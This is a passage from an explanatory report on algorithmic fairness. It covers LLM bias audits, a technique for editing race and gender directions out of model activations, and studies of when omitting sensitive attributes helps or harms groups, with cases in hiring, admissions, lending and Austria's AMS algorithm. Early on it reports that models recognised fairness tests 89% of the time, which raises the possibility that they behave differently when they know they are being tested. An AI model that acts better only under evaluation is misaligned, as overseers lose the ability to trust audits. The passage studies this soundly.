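Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points. The effect of a candidate's place in the list was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured, though the difference was not reliable.

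Models may behave well because the test is obvious. When asked afterwards about the purpose of a side-by-side comparison of identical candidates, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised some comparisons by varying the candidates' qualifications, which cut that figure to 2%, and they still found no reliable gap. But for lending and triage, their rankings were not precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid.

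These tests used short prompts, which can hide a gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) swapped names on real CVs from IT workers and told the models not to discriminate. With short prompts, the average gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. In some tests, they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

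Interview rates differed by up to 12 points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted the careers page's language about diversity. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations of their decisions, even where changing the name had reversed the outcome. Vohra and Ravikiran used only minimal prompts, so their results don't establish how the newest models would respond to Karvonen and Marks's longer ones.

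### Removing race from inside the model

A model can make equal decisions and still carry an internal trace of race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved applications with Black and white names at equal rates. They then examined its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The average difference in activations between the two groups grew through the layers until just before the end.

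Multiplying this difference by between 5 and 40 and adding it to the activations in the middle layers could reverse nearly all decisions in some tests. This change was much larger than the one a name causes in normal use, so the experiment shows that the trace can affect decisions but not whether it ordinarily does.

Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise such traces. Their method has four steps:

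1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that indicate a person's race and gender. At each layer, average the activations separately for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and scale the whole to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the model separates the groups.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
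4. While the model processes a real CV, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u. Do this at every layer and every word, for race and gender together.

The term v·u measures how far an activation lies along the direction u. For race alone, suppose the white average is 4 and the Black average is 2, so b is 3. Activations at 3.6 and 1.9 both move to 3, and every applicant ends up with the same value along u. Train then mask similarly gives every applicant the same value in a column of a table.

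The table shows selection-rate gaps, in percentage points, before and after the change, with Meta's description in the prompt. Each figure is an average over four instructions not to discriminate. A positive gap means Black or female candidates were selected at a higher rate than white or male ones, and a negative gap means the reverse.

| Model | Race, from names | Race, from college | Gender, from names |
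|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 2.6 → 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.0 → 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 6.8 → 2.4 |

For the college column, the researchers used anonymised CVs and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). A college also indicates prestige and region, so the original gap might not have been about race. But removing the direction, which the researchers had found using unrelated scenarios, still shrank the gap, which suggests that race at least partly explains it.

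Some gaps under individual instructions were larger than the averages. Under one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, and under another it favoured men by 3.2. Editing also raised that model's overall interview rate from 54% to 67% and lowered its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by 3.7 points. The other models' MMLU scores fell by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The CVs came with no record of how well each candidate would have done the job, so the study can't show whether the edited models chose better candidates.

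### A stronger form of unawareness?

Internal removal is stricter than ordinary unawareness in one respect. It restricts what the model computes, so it can work even when a CV states the applicant's race.

However, the method removes only one direction per attribute, and other directions, or combinations of them, may still carry information about race. Karvonen and Marks measured interview rates, not whether race was still recoverable, and they did not aim to erase every association with race or gender. Tripathy and Buckmann tried to trace the racial difference in Gemma to specific internal features and could not, which suggests that the difference is spread widely within the model.

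The method also requires its builder to be aware of the attribute, because finding the direction and checking that the gap has closed both require examples labelled by group. The examples can describe invented people, which avoids much of the privacy problem because an employer need not ask real applicants for their race. But someone must decide in advance which groups to cover. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and white, male and female. Covering age or disability would require separate labelled examples. The employer also needs access to the model's activations. The researchers tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for bias, but edited only open models.

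### What name-swap tests leave out

Swapping names on CVs shows whether a model reacts to the name (disparate treatment), but not whether its other criteria put a group at a disadvantage (disparate impact). Suppose a model marks down career breaks, and women have more of them. Both versions of each CV lose the same number of points, so the test shows no gap, even though the model rejects more women. To measure disparate impact, researchers need data on real applicants and the groups they belong to, as in audits of hiring tools in use.

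Names are also a weak signal of race. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names also suggest social class, that models may not register every name equally, and that results may not apply to dialect, photographs or explicit statements. Their test used only 12 invented profiles for each kind of decision. Karvonen and Marks used real CVs but generally left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would supply.

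## When does leaving the attribute out hurt the disadvantaged group?

Leaving out a sensitive attribute hurts a disadvantaged group when its members do better than other people with the same inputs. An unaware model gives everyone with the same inputs the same prediction, which mostly reflects the larger group, so the disadvantaged group's predictions are lower than they would be with the attribute included. In the earlier pay example, leaving the attribute out instead raised Group 2's predicted pay, because the group earned less than others with the same education.

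### One score with two meanings

Suppose a college uses an entrance test to predict which applicants will succeed. The test understates group B's ability, perhaps because their schools prepared them less well for it. Group A makes up 90% of the applicants at each score.

| Test score | Group A: would succeed | Group B: would succeed | Unaware model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 65% | 51.5% |
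| 80 | 60% | 75% | 61.5% |

The unaware prediction is the average for everyone with the same score. For a score of 70, it is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 65% = 51.5%, which is 1.5 points too high for group A and 13.5 points too low for group B. If the college uses the unaware model and admits everyone with a predicted chance of at least 60%, it rejects every group B applicant who scored 70, although 65% of them would have succeeded. It would admit these applicants if it used an aware model.

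Admitting members of group B with lower test scores need not reduce the number of students who succeed. Suppose 1,000 people got each score and the college has 1,000 places. With the unaware model, the college admits everyone who scored 80, which is 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 615 of them succeed. With the aware model, it first admits all 200 members of group B and then 800 members of group A who scored 80, and 620 succeed. But 100 members of group A lose their places to people with lower test scores, which many would consider unfair.

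Train then mask, which gives everyone the same value of the attribute when making decisions, would not help here. If the college entered everyone as group A, a group B applicant with a score of 70 would get a prediction of 50%, slightly worse than with the unaware model.

### Accurate predictions first, equity afterwards

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a concern for equity is no reason to change how a model predicts. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

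1. The college cares about how well its students do and about how many come from the disadvantaged group.
2. However many it admits from each group, it does best to take the members of that group who are most likely to succeed.
3. To find them, it needs the most accurate predictions it can get, and discarding race may throw away useful information.
4. The college should therefore express its concern for equity by changing how many people it admits from each group, which it can do with separate cut-offs.

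Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a version of this. Let θ be an applicant's expected outcome and ψ the weight that society gives to good outcomes in the applicant's group. The college aims to maximize the sum of ψ·θ over the people it admits, so its best policy is to admit applicants from the highest ψ·θ down until the places run out. Suppose ψ is 1 for group A and 1.2 for group B, and the last place goes to someone with ψ·θ of 60%. The cut-off for θ is then 60% for group A and 60%/1.2 = 50% for group B. Changing the weights changes the cut-offs but not θ, so the college would want the same prediction model whatever its views on equity.

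### A simulated college class

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the argument using data from a national survey that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. The sample contained 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The models predicted whether a student's college grade point average (GPA) would fall below 2.75, as it did for 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students. The inputs included high school grades and scores on tests of reading, maths, science and social studies.

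The researchers compared a race-blind model, a race-aware model and a "preprocessed" model, which adjusted the inputs so that Black and white students had the same average grades and test scores. They then simulated a college that admitted half of the students. To vary the Black share of the class, they ranked Black and white students on separate lists. The table compares classes with the same academic standard, meaning that 14% of the students in each had a GPA below 2.75. The head counts are estimates calculated from the shares, assuming that every student in the sample counted equally.

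| Model | Black share of the class | Black students admitted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% | 165 |
| Preprocessed | 11% | 260 |
| Race-aware | 19% | 450 |

All three models could use separate cut-offs for Black and white students, so the differences come from the quality of the predictions. But if the estimates are right, the race-aware college admitted nearly all of the 469 Black students, which would require a much lower cut-off for them than for white students. With a single cut-off, adding race to the model would probably not produce a class that was 19% Black.

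The race-blind model did worse because grades and test scores predicted college performance differently for Black and white students. It placed some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth, although the race-aware model placed them in the safest tenth. As a result, it rejected some strong Black applicants while admitting weaker ones.

The simulation covers only people who had already got into a college, and a GPA of 2.75 may not mean the same thing at different colleges. American colleges also have much less freedom to act on the result now. An Inside Higher Ed essay about the simulation notes that the Supreme Court in 2023 rejected the way Harvard and the University of North Carolina considered race in admissions.

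### When an input is biased

An input can also mean different things for different groups because someone recorded it unfairly. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a hypothetical firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest rating. A model without gender as an input relies on the ratings because they help predict men's sales, and so it underestimates women's. A model with gender as an input can learn to use the ratings for men and ignore them for women.

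Another example is a city where Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate and the police catch every offender, but half the arrests of Black residents are false. Black residents then have twice as many arrests per person as white residents. A race-blind model that uses past arrests to predict who will miss a court date would generally rate Black defendants as riskier. A race-aware model can learn that an arrest is weaker evidence of risk when the person is Black.

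In both examples, the labels are accurate because the firm knows what each employee sold and the court knows who failed to appear. Training the aware model on these labels can therefore reveal bias in the inputs.

### Women's risk of reoffending

Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime in future than men with similar criminal histories, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A risk score that ignores gender can therefore overestimate women's risk and encourage judges to treat them too harshly. To avoid this, some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk assessment tools for women and men.

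Suppose 80% of defendants with a certain record are men, and 35% of the men and 20% of the women would reoffend. A gender-blind model would give all of these defendants a risk score of 32%. A judge who detains people above 30% would detain the women, even though their actual risk is 20%. Including gender would correct this, but it would raise the men's score slightly, from 32% to 35%.

In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude more broadly that rules limiting the influence of race or gender on decisions typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that another policy would do better on all the goals at stake.

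### A hiring simulation

Removing gender can also reduce the number of women an employer selects. Reid and O'Callaghan generated artificial records of job applicants for *Ignorance isn't bliss*, a post published by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. About a third of the applicants were women, and the company had hired about 20% of all applicants. A model used experience and gender to predict who had been hired.

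| | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 74% |
| Women's share of those selected | 27% | 17% |

In these data, many suitable women had less experience than equally suitable men. The model that used gender compensated by giving men a lower score than women with the same experience. The model without gender could not do this, so it selected more unsuitable men and missed suitable women.

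The fall in accuracy is not very informative, since a model that rejected everyone would have been correct about 80% of the time. The fall in women's share is more striking, but Reid and O'Callaghan designed the data so that experience would understate women's suitability. The simulation shows that removing gender can hurt women, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Reid and O'Callaghan say that the effect varies and that removing a protected attribute may sometimes make outcomes more equal, as some experiments on real data have found.

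### Leaving out income

The same reasoning applies to income. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* compares two applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT, a college admissions test. One comes from a Chicago suburb with excellent schools and a median family income of $145,000, and the other from a city neighbourhood where the median is under $20,000. The second applicant probably had to overcome far more to get that score. A model with no information about the applicants' circumstances has to treat the two scores as equivalent.

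In lending, income can help distinguish a creditworthy applicant from riskier neighbours. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank will still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. The bank might leave out the better data deliberately, or because nobody thought to include it.

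### Why training with the attribute may not be enough

A disparate learning process uses the attribute in training but doesn't need it to make decisions. Lipton and colleagues show that such a process can harm some members of the group it is meant to help.

Researchers invented 2,000 job applicants whose past employers had hired purely on experience. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men about 11, and the women tended to have longer hair. The researchers then applied a disparate learning process developed by Zafar and colleagues to equalise men's and women's hiring rates. The resulting formula nearly equalised the rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the old employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

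The formula doesn't include gender, so it can only raise the women's hiring rate by giving higher scores for characteristics that are more common among women. This also helps men who have those characteristics and hurts women who lack them.

Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of this in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they introduced bias by changing 25% of the women's admissions to rejections. They trained an ordinary model and a disparate learning process on half of the records and compared them on the other half. The disparate learning process rejected 43 people whom the ordinary model would have admitted. Five were women, whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants, so a correction intended to help women led to their rejection. The number is small, and the bias was artificial.

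Group thresholds avoid the problem because nobody loses a place for being atypical of their gender. They admit the members of each group who are most likely to succeed. Compared with any other rule that admits the same share of each group, their decisions are on average at least as accurate. With the ordinary model, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The disparate learning process raised this to 77.6%, and group thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy. Lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point brought the two rates almost level.

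If the other inputs reveal gender completely, a powerful enough disparate learning process can reconstruct it and treat men and women differently. Lipton and colleagues argue that the resulting formula should be as legally suspect as one that uses gender openly. They add that these methods give employers an incentive to collect inputs that predict gender but have nothing to do with the job.

### Biased labels

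The case for an aware model is weaker when the labels are biased. In the college example, if examiners mark group B's work so harshly that its recorded success rates are 40% and 50% instead of 65% and 75%, an aware model learns all of this bias and ranks every member of group B below members of group A with the same test score. An unaware model predicts 49% and 59% for both groups, so group B suffers much less.

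Rambachan and colleagues argue that even biased labels are worth using. In their account, a decision-maker who wants what is best for society trains a model on the recorded outcomes, with the sensitive attribute included, and then adjusts its predictions according to her beliefs about the bias. If she knows that the examiners lowered group B's success rate by 25 percentage points, she can add them back. She should ignore the data only if she thinks the recorded outcomes are unrelated to the real ones.

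However, she can't work out from the biased records that the right correction is 25 points. She needs other evidence, such as a sample of work marked anonymously. Group B would be better off with the unaware model than with uncorrected predictions from the aware one.

A shorter paper by the same economists, *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), accepts that their results may not apply everywhere, because in many decisions nobody has defined precisely what the model should predict. Its example is the health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were. Adding race to such a model might improve its predictions of cost, but cost would still be the wrong target. Arrests are a similarly flawed measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some model builders therefore predict only arrests for violent crime,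 which researchers believe are less affected by bias.

Past discrimination can bias the records in a group's favour. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* describes judges who release Black defendants only if their risk is especially low. Those released miss fewer court dates than released white defendants, so a model trained on them predicts low risk for Black defendants. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the opposite case, in which a manager feels threatened by competent women and hires only those who interviewed badly. A model trained on the women he hired would underestimate other women.

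### Small groups

The argument also assumes that there is enough data to learn how each group differs. In practice, predictions for a smaller group will often be less reliable. Suppose the college has records of only 20 past students from group B who scored 70. Even if each had a 65% chance of success, there is about a one-in-four chance that fewer than 12 succeeded. An aware model that relied on these records alone would then estimate their chances at below 60% and wrongly reject later applicants like them. Rambachan and colleagues leave this problem out by assuming that an algorithm reveals the true relationships.

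### Decision-makers who don't care about equity

Many organisations that build these models aren't particularly concerned with equity, and some may want to discriminate. An employer interested only in performance would still choose the aware model in the entrance-test example, and group B would benefit. But if group B performed worse than group A members with the same score, that employer would use the attribute against them.

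Rambachan and colleagues also study how a regulator should deal with firms that place less value on good outcomes in the disadvantaged group. If all firms were like this, the regulator should ban the use of group membership and allow only inputs that help predict performance. If the regulator banned only group membership, a discriminatory firm would use every other input it could, even irrelevant ones, to screen out the group. But a regulator who doesn't know which inputs are relevant risks banning some that honest firms need.

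The proposed solution is to make firms disclose their data, training method and decision rule. The regulator could then see which inputs predict performance, allow those and ban the rest. In the model, this eliminates discrimination. Disclosing only the decision rule would not work, because the regulator still couldn't tell whether a firm had a good reason for using an input.

The proposed rule bans the use of group membership even with full disclosure. But this part of the analysis assumes that group membership predicts nothing once the other relevant inputs are known. That assumption fails for the entrance test, where group B does better than group A at the same score. The result therefore doesn't contradict the case for aware models or show that a regulator should ban the attribute in such cases.

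### When separate cut-offs are unlawful

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument relies on separate cut-offs to promote equity. If the law forbids them, as it does in some settings, the choice of model matters more. Suppose group B's success rates were 35% and 45%, and the college had to use a single cut-off of 55%. At a score of 80, the unaware model would predict 58.5% for everyone, so the college would admit applicants from both groups. The aware model would predict 60% for group A and 45% for group B, so the college would reject all of group B. A college that wanted to admit some of group B would have a reason to prefer the unaware model, even though it is less accurate.

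Qualified people can also have unequal chances when the attribute is left out. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) used American survey data to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills every month for a year. The model used only assets, debts and income. Among people who did pay, those with no education beyond high school were less likely to pass at every cut-off than those with more education. The model couldn't fully distinguish reliable payers on low incomes from other people with similar finances, so it gave the reliable payers lower scores than they deserved.

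Reich proves that when a smaller share of one group is qualified and predictions are imperfect, a lender has only two ways to give that group's qualified members an equal chance. It can approve a larger share of the group than is qualified, or it can predict the group's outcomes more accurately than everyone else's. She recommends collecting more data about disadvantaged applicants, such as evidence that would identify reliable payers on low incomes. This could help them without a lower cut-off, but the lender would have to pay for the extra data and the applicants would give up more privacy.

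## When does leaving the attribute out make outcomes more equal?

Leaving out a sensitive attribute makes outcomes more equal when the attribute would lower the disadvantaged group's predictions and the remaining inputs don't fully replace it. The pay example illustrated this with invented numbers, and Höltgen and Oliver (2025) tested it on census and jobseeker records in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*. Their models trained without the attribute often had much smaller gaps in selection rates between groups than those trained with it, and were almost as accurate. They argue that unawareness can reduce discrimination, but they don't claim that it is enough to prevent it.

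### Equally accurate models that select different people

Several models can predict about equally well overall but give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity. The "Rashomon set" contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of a reference model's.

Disagreements reduce accuracy only slightly when they concern people near the cut-off. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, half from each group, and hires everyone with at least a 50% chance of doing the job well. In Group 2, 100 applicants have a 52% chance. Hiring them all would be right for 52 of them, and rejecting them all would be right for 48. Rejecting them therefore means four fewer correct decisions in 1,000, which lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but it lowers Group 2's selection rate by 20 points.

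Höltgen and Oliver prove a general version. Reversing the best decision about someone whose chance is λ away from 50% lowers the expected accuracy of that decision by 2λ. If everyone's chance is at least c away from 50%, a model that is ε less accurate than the best one can disagree with it about at most ε/(2c) of people. With ε at 1% and c at 5%, that is 10% of people. The selection-rate gap can change by at most this share divided by the smaller group's share of the population, which is 20 percentage points if the groups are equal in size. A real pair of models may differ by much less than these limits.

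An employer that chooses among such models on accuracy alone may pick an unnecessarily unequal one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) frames the practical question as how much of a disparity a company could remove by searching the Rashomon set for a fairer model instead of picking one without regard to fairness. Some legal scholars think companies have a duty to search. However, Globus-Harris and Garg, in *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity*, note that the search needs a lot of computing and doesn't easily guarantee that a model will be as fair on new data. Jain, Wang and colleagues, in *Allocation Multiplicity*, also question whether the Rashomon set can deliver the benefits others have promised.

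A developer can easily get one alternative model by deleting the attribute's column and retraining. The new model's outcomes may not be more equal than the original's, so the developer still has to compare the two.

### How a fixed penalty widens the gap

Höltgen and Oliver concentrate on logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up the weighted inputs to get a number z, called the logit, and converts this into a probability:

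p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If group membership is an input, its weight shifts z by the same amount for every member of the group, but the effect on each person's probability depends on their z before the shift. Suppose belonging to Group 2 lowers z by 0.75.

| Prediction for a member of Group 1 | Prediction for a member of Group 2 with the same other inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (z = 2.94) | 90% (z = 2.20) | 5 points |
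| 68% (z = 0.75) | 50% (z = 0) | 18 points |
| 10% (z = −2.20) | 5% (z = −2.94) | 5 points |

The penalty matters most for predictions near 50%, which is often the cut-off. Someone in Group 1 with a prediction of 60% passes, while someone in Group 2 with the same education and experience gets 41% and fails.

Training must fit one penalty to the whole population. If the real difference between the groups is about 5 points everywhere, a penalty of 0.75 greatly exaggerates it at the cut-off. But if people in Group 2 near the cut-off actually succeed 18 points less often, the model's prediction for them is accurate. Logistic regression can therefore overstate a group difference, but it doesn't always do so.

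A cut-off can also magnify a difference that the model has measured correctly. Suppose everyone in Group 1 has a 51% chance of success and everyone in Group 2 has 49%. An aware model with perfectly calibrated scores selects all of Group 1 and none of Group 2, so a 2-point gap in base rates becomes a 100-point gap in selection rates. If the groups are equal in size and there are no other inputs, an unaware model predicts 50% for everyone and selects them all. The gap in selection rates disappears, and accuracy falls from 51% to 50%.

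Höltgen and Oliver prove that a calibrated model's selection-rate gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap when every score above the cut-off is at least as common in the advantaged group and every score below it is at least as common in the disadvantaged group. This undermines the common defence that aware models only reflect inequality already in the data.

### Predicting income from education alone

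The effect is easiest to see in a small model that Höltgen and Oliver trained on New York census data. It used people's education, either alone or together with their sex, to predict whether they earned at least $50,000 a year. The researchers tried logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Model | Degree men needed | Degree women needed | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
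|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | Associate's | Master's | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Aware boosted trees | Bachelor's | Master's | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Unaware logistic regression | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

With logistic regression, leaving out sex changed a 26.5-point gap in favour of men into a 6-point gap in favour of women. The new gap favoured women because more of them had advanced degrees, especially master's degrees. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

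The boosted trees help to separate two causes of the original gap. They can vary the penalty by level of education, and their gap was 17.7 points. The other 8.8 points came from logistic regression's fixed penalty, which overstated men's incomes near the cut-off and let in men with a two-year associate's degree. The 17.7 points are harder to dismiss as a modelling error, because the boosted trees rejected women with bachelor's degrees after estimating that fewer than half of them earned $50,000.

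The unaware model selects these women anyway, and it slightly overestimates women's incomes at the cut-off. The overestimate is a mistake for a lender that wants to know who has the income to repay, but it may be an improvement for an employer that uses past pay to measure ability, because the women may have earned less than equally able men.

### Larger experiments

Höltgen and Oliver then used fuller sets of inputs from United States census surveys and records of jobseekers in German-speaking Switzerland. They trained aware and unaware versions of each model on the same random splits of the data. The table describes the data and the aware models.

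| Data and predicted outcome | Attribute | Records | Base-rate gap | Accuracy (logistic / trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: income above $50,000 | Sex | 1,664,500 | 15 points | 77.4% / 82.1% |
| Census: income above $50,000 | Race | 1,445,699 | 14 points | 77.1% / 81.8% |
| Census: employed | Sex | 3,236,107 | 6 points | 77.9% / 83.2% |
| Census: employed | Race | 2,796,670 | 6 points | 78.1% / 83.2% |
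| Swiss: at least 6 months' work in the next 2 years | Gender | 69,372 | 4 points | 65.0% / 66.2% |
| Swiss: at least 6 months' work in the next 2 years | Citizenship | 69,372 | 17 points | 65.0% / 66.2% |

Leaving out the attribute cut the selection-rate gap between groups by roughly 15% to 80%. It sometimes increased accuracy and never reduced it by as much as 1%. On the census data, accuracy depended far more on whether the model was logistic regression or boosted trees than on whether it used the attribute.

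Leaving out sex produced the largest cuts in the gap, about 80%, with logistic regression on the income data and with boosted trees on the employment data. The employment gap was smaller at the start, so cutting it changed the number of people selected by less.

On the income data, logistic regression lowered women's logits by 0.86. Höltgen and Oliver also estimated the effect of removing this penalty without retraining, which amounts to train then mask with everyone entered as a man. The women whom the penalty pushed below the cut-off made up 6.9% of everyone in the data, and women overall made up 48%, so removing it would raise women's selection rate by about 14 percentage points.

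Leaving out race cut the gap by only about 20%. Proxies may explain the difference, since the inputs still included place of birth in the income data and ancestry in the employment data.

Ghili and colleagues had found almost no benefit from leaving gender out of the Adult data. The contrast is surprising because both studies predicted income from American census surveys. One likely reason is that relationship status in the Adult data separates husbands from wives, while the newer census data groups them together. Much of the benefit of leaving gender out may therefore depend on how relationship status is coded.

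These experiments measured gaps in selection rates, not error rates, and mostly used a 50% cut-off. Höltgen and Oliver did not compare unawareness with other corrections, such as group thresholds, because they wanted to show how much a basic modelling choice can matter. They recommend testing models both with and without the attribute where possible, and warn that leaving it out may do more harm than good in some health settings.

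### Austria's jobseeker algorithm

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers would have had to use it from January 2021, according to a ruling by the country's high administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The AMS planned to give most support to people with middling chances, reasoning that those with good chances needed less help and those with poor chances would benefit less from expensive training.

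Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) published the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. People with more than a 66% predicted chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months went into the high group. People with less than a 25% predicted chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years went into the low group. Everyone else went into the middle group.

The published formula for the seven-month prediction starts with a young Austrian man with no qualifications beyond compulsory schooling, no health impairment, a steady work history and a home in a favourable job market. His estimated chance is 52%. The formula subtracts 0.14 from the logit for being a woman, which lowers the chance to 49%, and another 0.15 for caring responsibilities, which lowers it to 45%. The system counted caring responsibilities only for women.

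The table shows how the system would have sorted about 270,000 men and 170,000 women with complete work records at the start of their unemployment. The middle share is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | 39% | 21% |
| Middle chances (most support) | 58% | 74% |
| Low chances | 3% | 5% |

The published penalty of 0.14 for women was in the seven-month formula, which determined who was in the high group. It would have moved some women from the high group into the middle, where they would have had a better chance of training. The two-year prediction determined who was in the low group, and Holl and colleagues do not give its weights. Critics accused the system of discriminating against women, and Höltgen and Oliver point to the larger share of women in the low group. The system could therefore improve some women's access to support while denying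 it to others.

Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they approximated the two-year prediction using the Swiss records. They put people in the low group if their chance of working at least six of the next 24 months was below 25%.

| Model | Men in low group | Women in low group | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 0.680 |
| Unaware logistic regression | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 0.680 |
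| Aware boosted trees | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 0.700 |
| Unaware boosted trees | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, leaving out gender would have kept about 22 more women per 1,000 eligible for training and excluded about 6 more men per 1,000. The AUC barely changed. With logistic regression, the gap was already small, so a fixed penalty can't be the only way a model that includes the sensitive attribute produces unequal results.

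The Swiss results are only a rough guide to Austria, because the inputs and the job markets differ. A nearly unchanged AUC also doesn't show that training would have been equally effective, because neither model predicts who benefits from training. Höltgen and Oliver criticise the AMS for assuming that people with middling chances benefit most.

The AMS never introduced the system nationwide. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, and the AMS deleted the data. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court ruled in the AMS's favour on 1 September 2025. The head of the AMS says in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the agency will not revive the project.

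Other employment services could use the same prediction in the opposite way. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) builds models of long-term unemployment from German records. It leaves gender and nationality out of the models but uses them in the audit. It considers giving support to the 10% of cases with the highest risk, the 25% with the highest risk, or the middle 50%. If support goes to those at highest risk, a prediction that a woman will struggle to find work helps her qualify. Leaving out gender could then mean that fewer women get support, even though it improves their predicted prospects.

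### The case for keeping every variable

Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, defend the opposite policy of training on all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones, and assessing fairness afterwards. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not discuss Höltgen and Oliver's results.

One argument for including sensitive variables starts from the claim that a model trained on fewer variables can't have a lower error than the best model trained on all of them. Leaving out the sensitive ones may make the model less fair, equally fair or fairer. The full model is preferable if fairness falls and no worse if it stays the same, so the argument's conclusion is that the full model is usually the better choice.

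Counting the cases doesn't show how often each occurs. In Höltgen and Oliver's main experiments, leaving out the attribute generally reduced the selection-rate gap, which is the third case. The claim about error also applies most clearly to the training data. On new data, an extra variable can make predictions slightly worse, and some of Höltgen and Oliver's unaware models were more accurate than the aware ones.

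Danesi and colleagues also address the third case. If the smaller model treats some members of a disadvantaged group more fairly, the organisation can use its predictions for those people and the full model's predictions for everyone else. They show that this raises the average squared error by at most the largest squared error among the replaced predictions, multiplied by the group's share of the population. For yes-or-no decisions, that limit can be as high as the group's share, so it is not very useful when the group is women, who are about half the population.

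In the education example, using the unaware logistic regression for women and the aware one for men would select 44.9% of women and 47.7% of men. This 2.8-point gap is smaller than either model's own gap, but the combined rule would openly hold women to a higher standard, because they would still need a bachelor's degree while men would need only an associate's. The organisation would also need to know each applicant's sex to apply the rule.

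### Why the findings point in different directions

The experiments in which omission helps are consistent with those in which it hurts, because including an attribute can lower or raise a group's predictions. In Höltgen and Oliver's education example, women earned less than men with the same education, so including sex lowered the predictions for women. In the entrance-test example, members of group B did better than others with the same score, so including group membership raised their predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulated college likewise admitted more Black students at the same academic standard when its model included race.

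In the pay example, omitting the group attribute helps Group 2 if its members earned less than others with the same education, and hurts them if they earned more. In the original version, they had earned 10 less, and omission raised their average prediction by 8 relative to Group 1's. If they had instead earned 10 more, the aware model would have put them 6 ahead on average and the unaware model 2 behind, so omission would have lowered their relative average by 8. Strong proxies shrink the effect in either direction.

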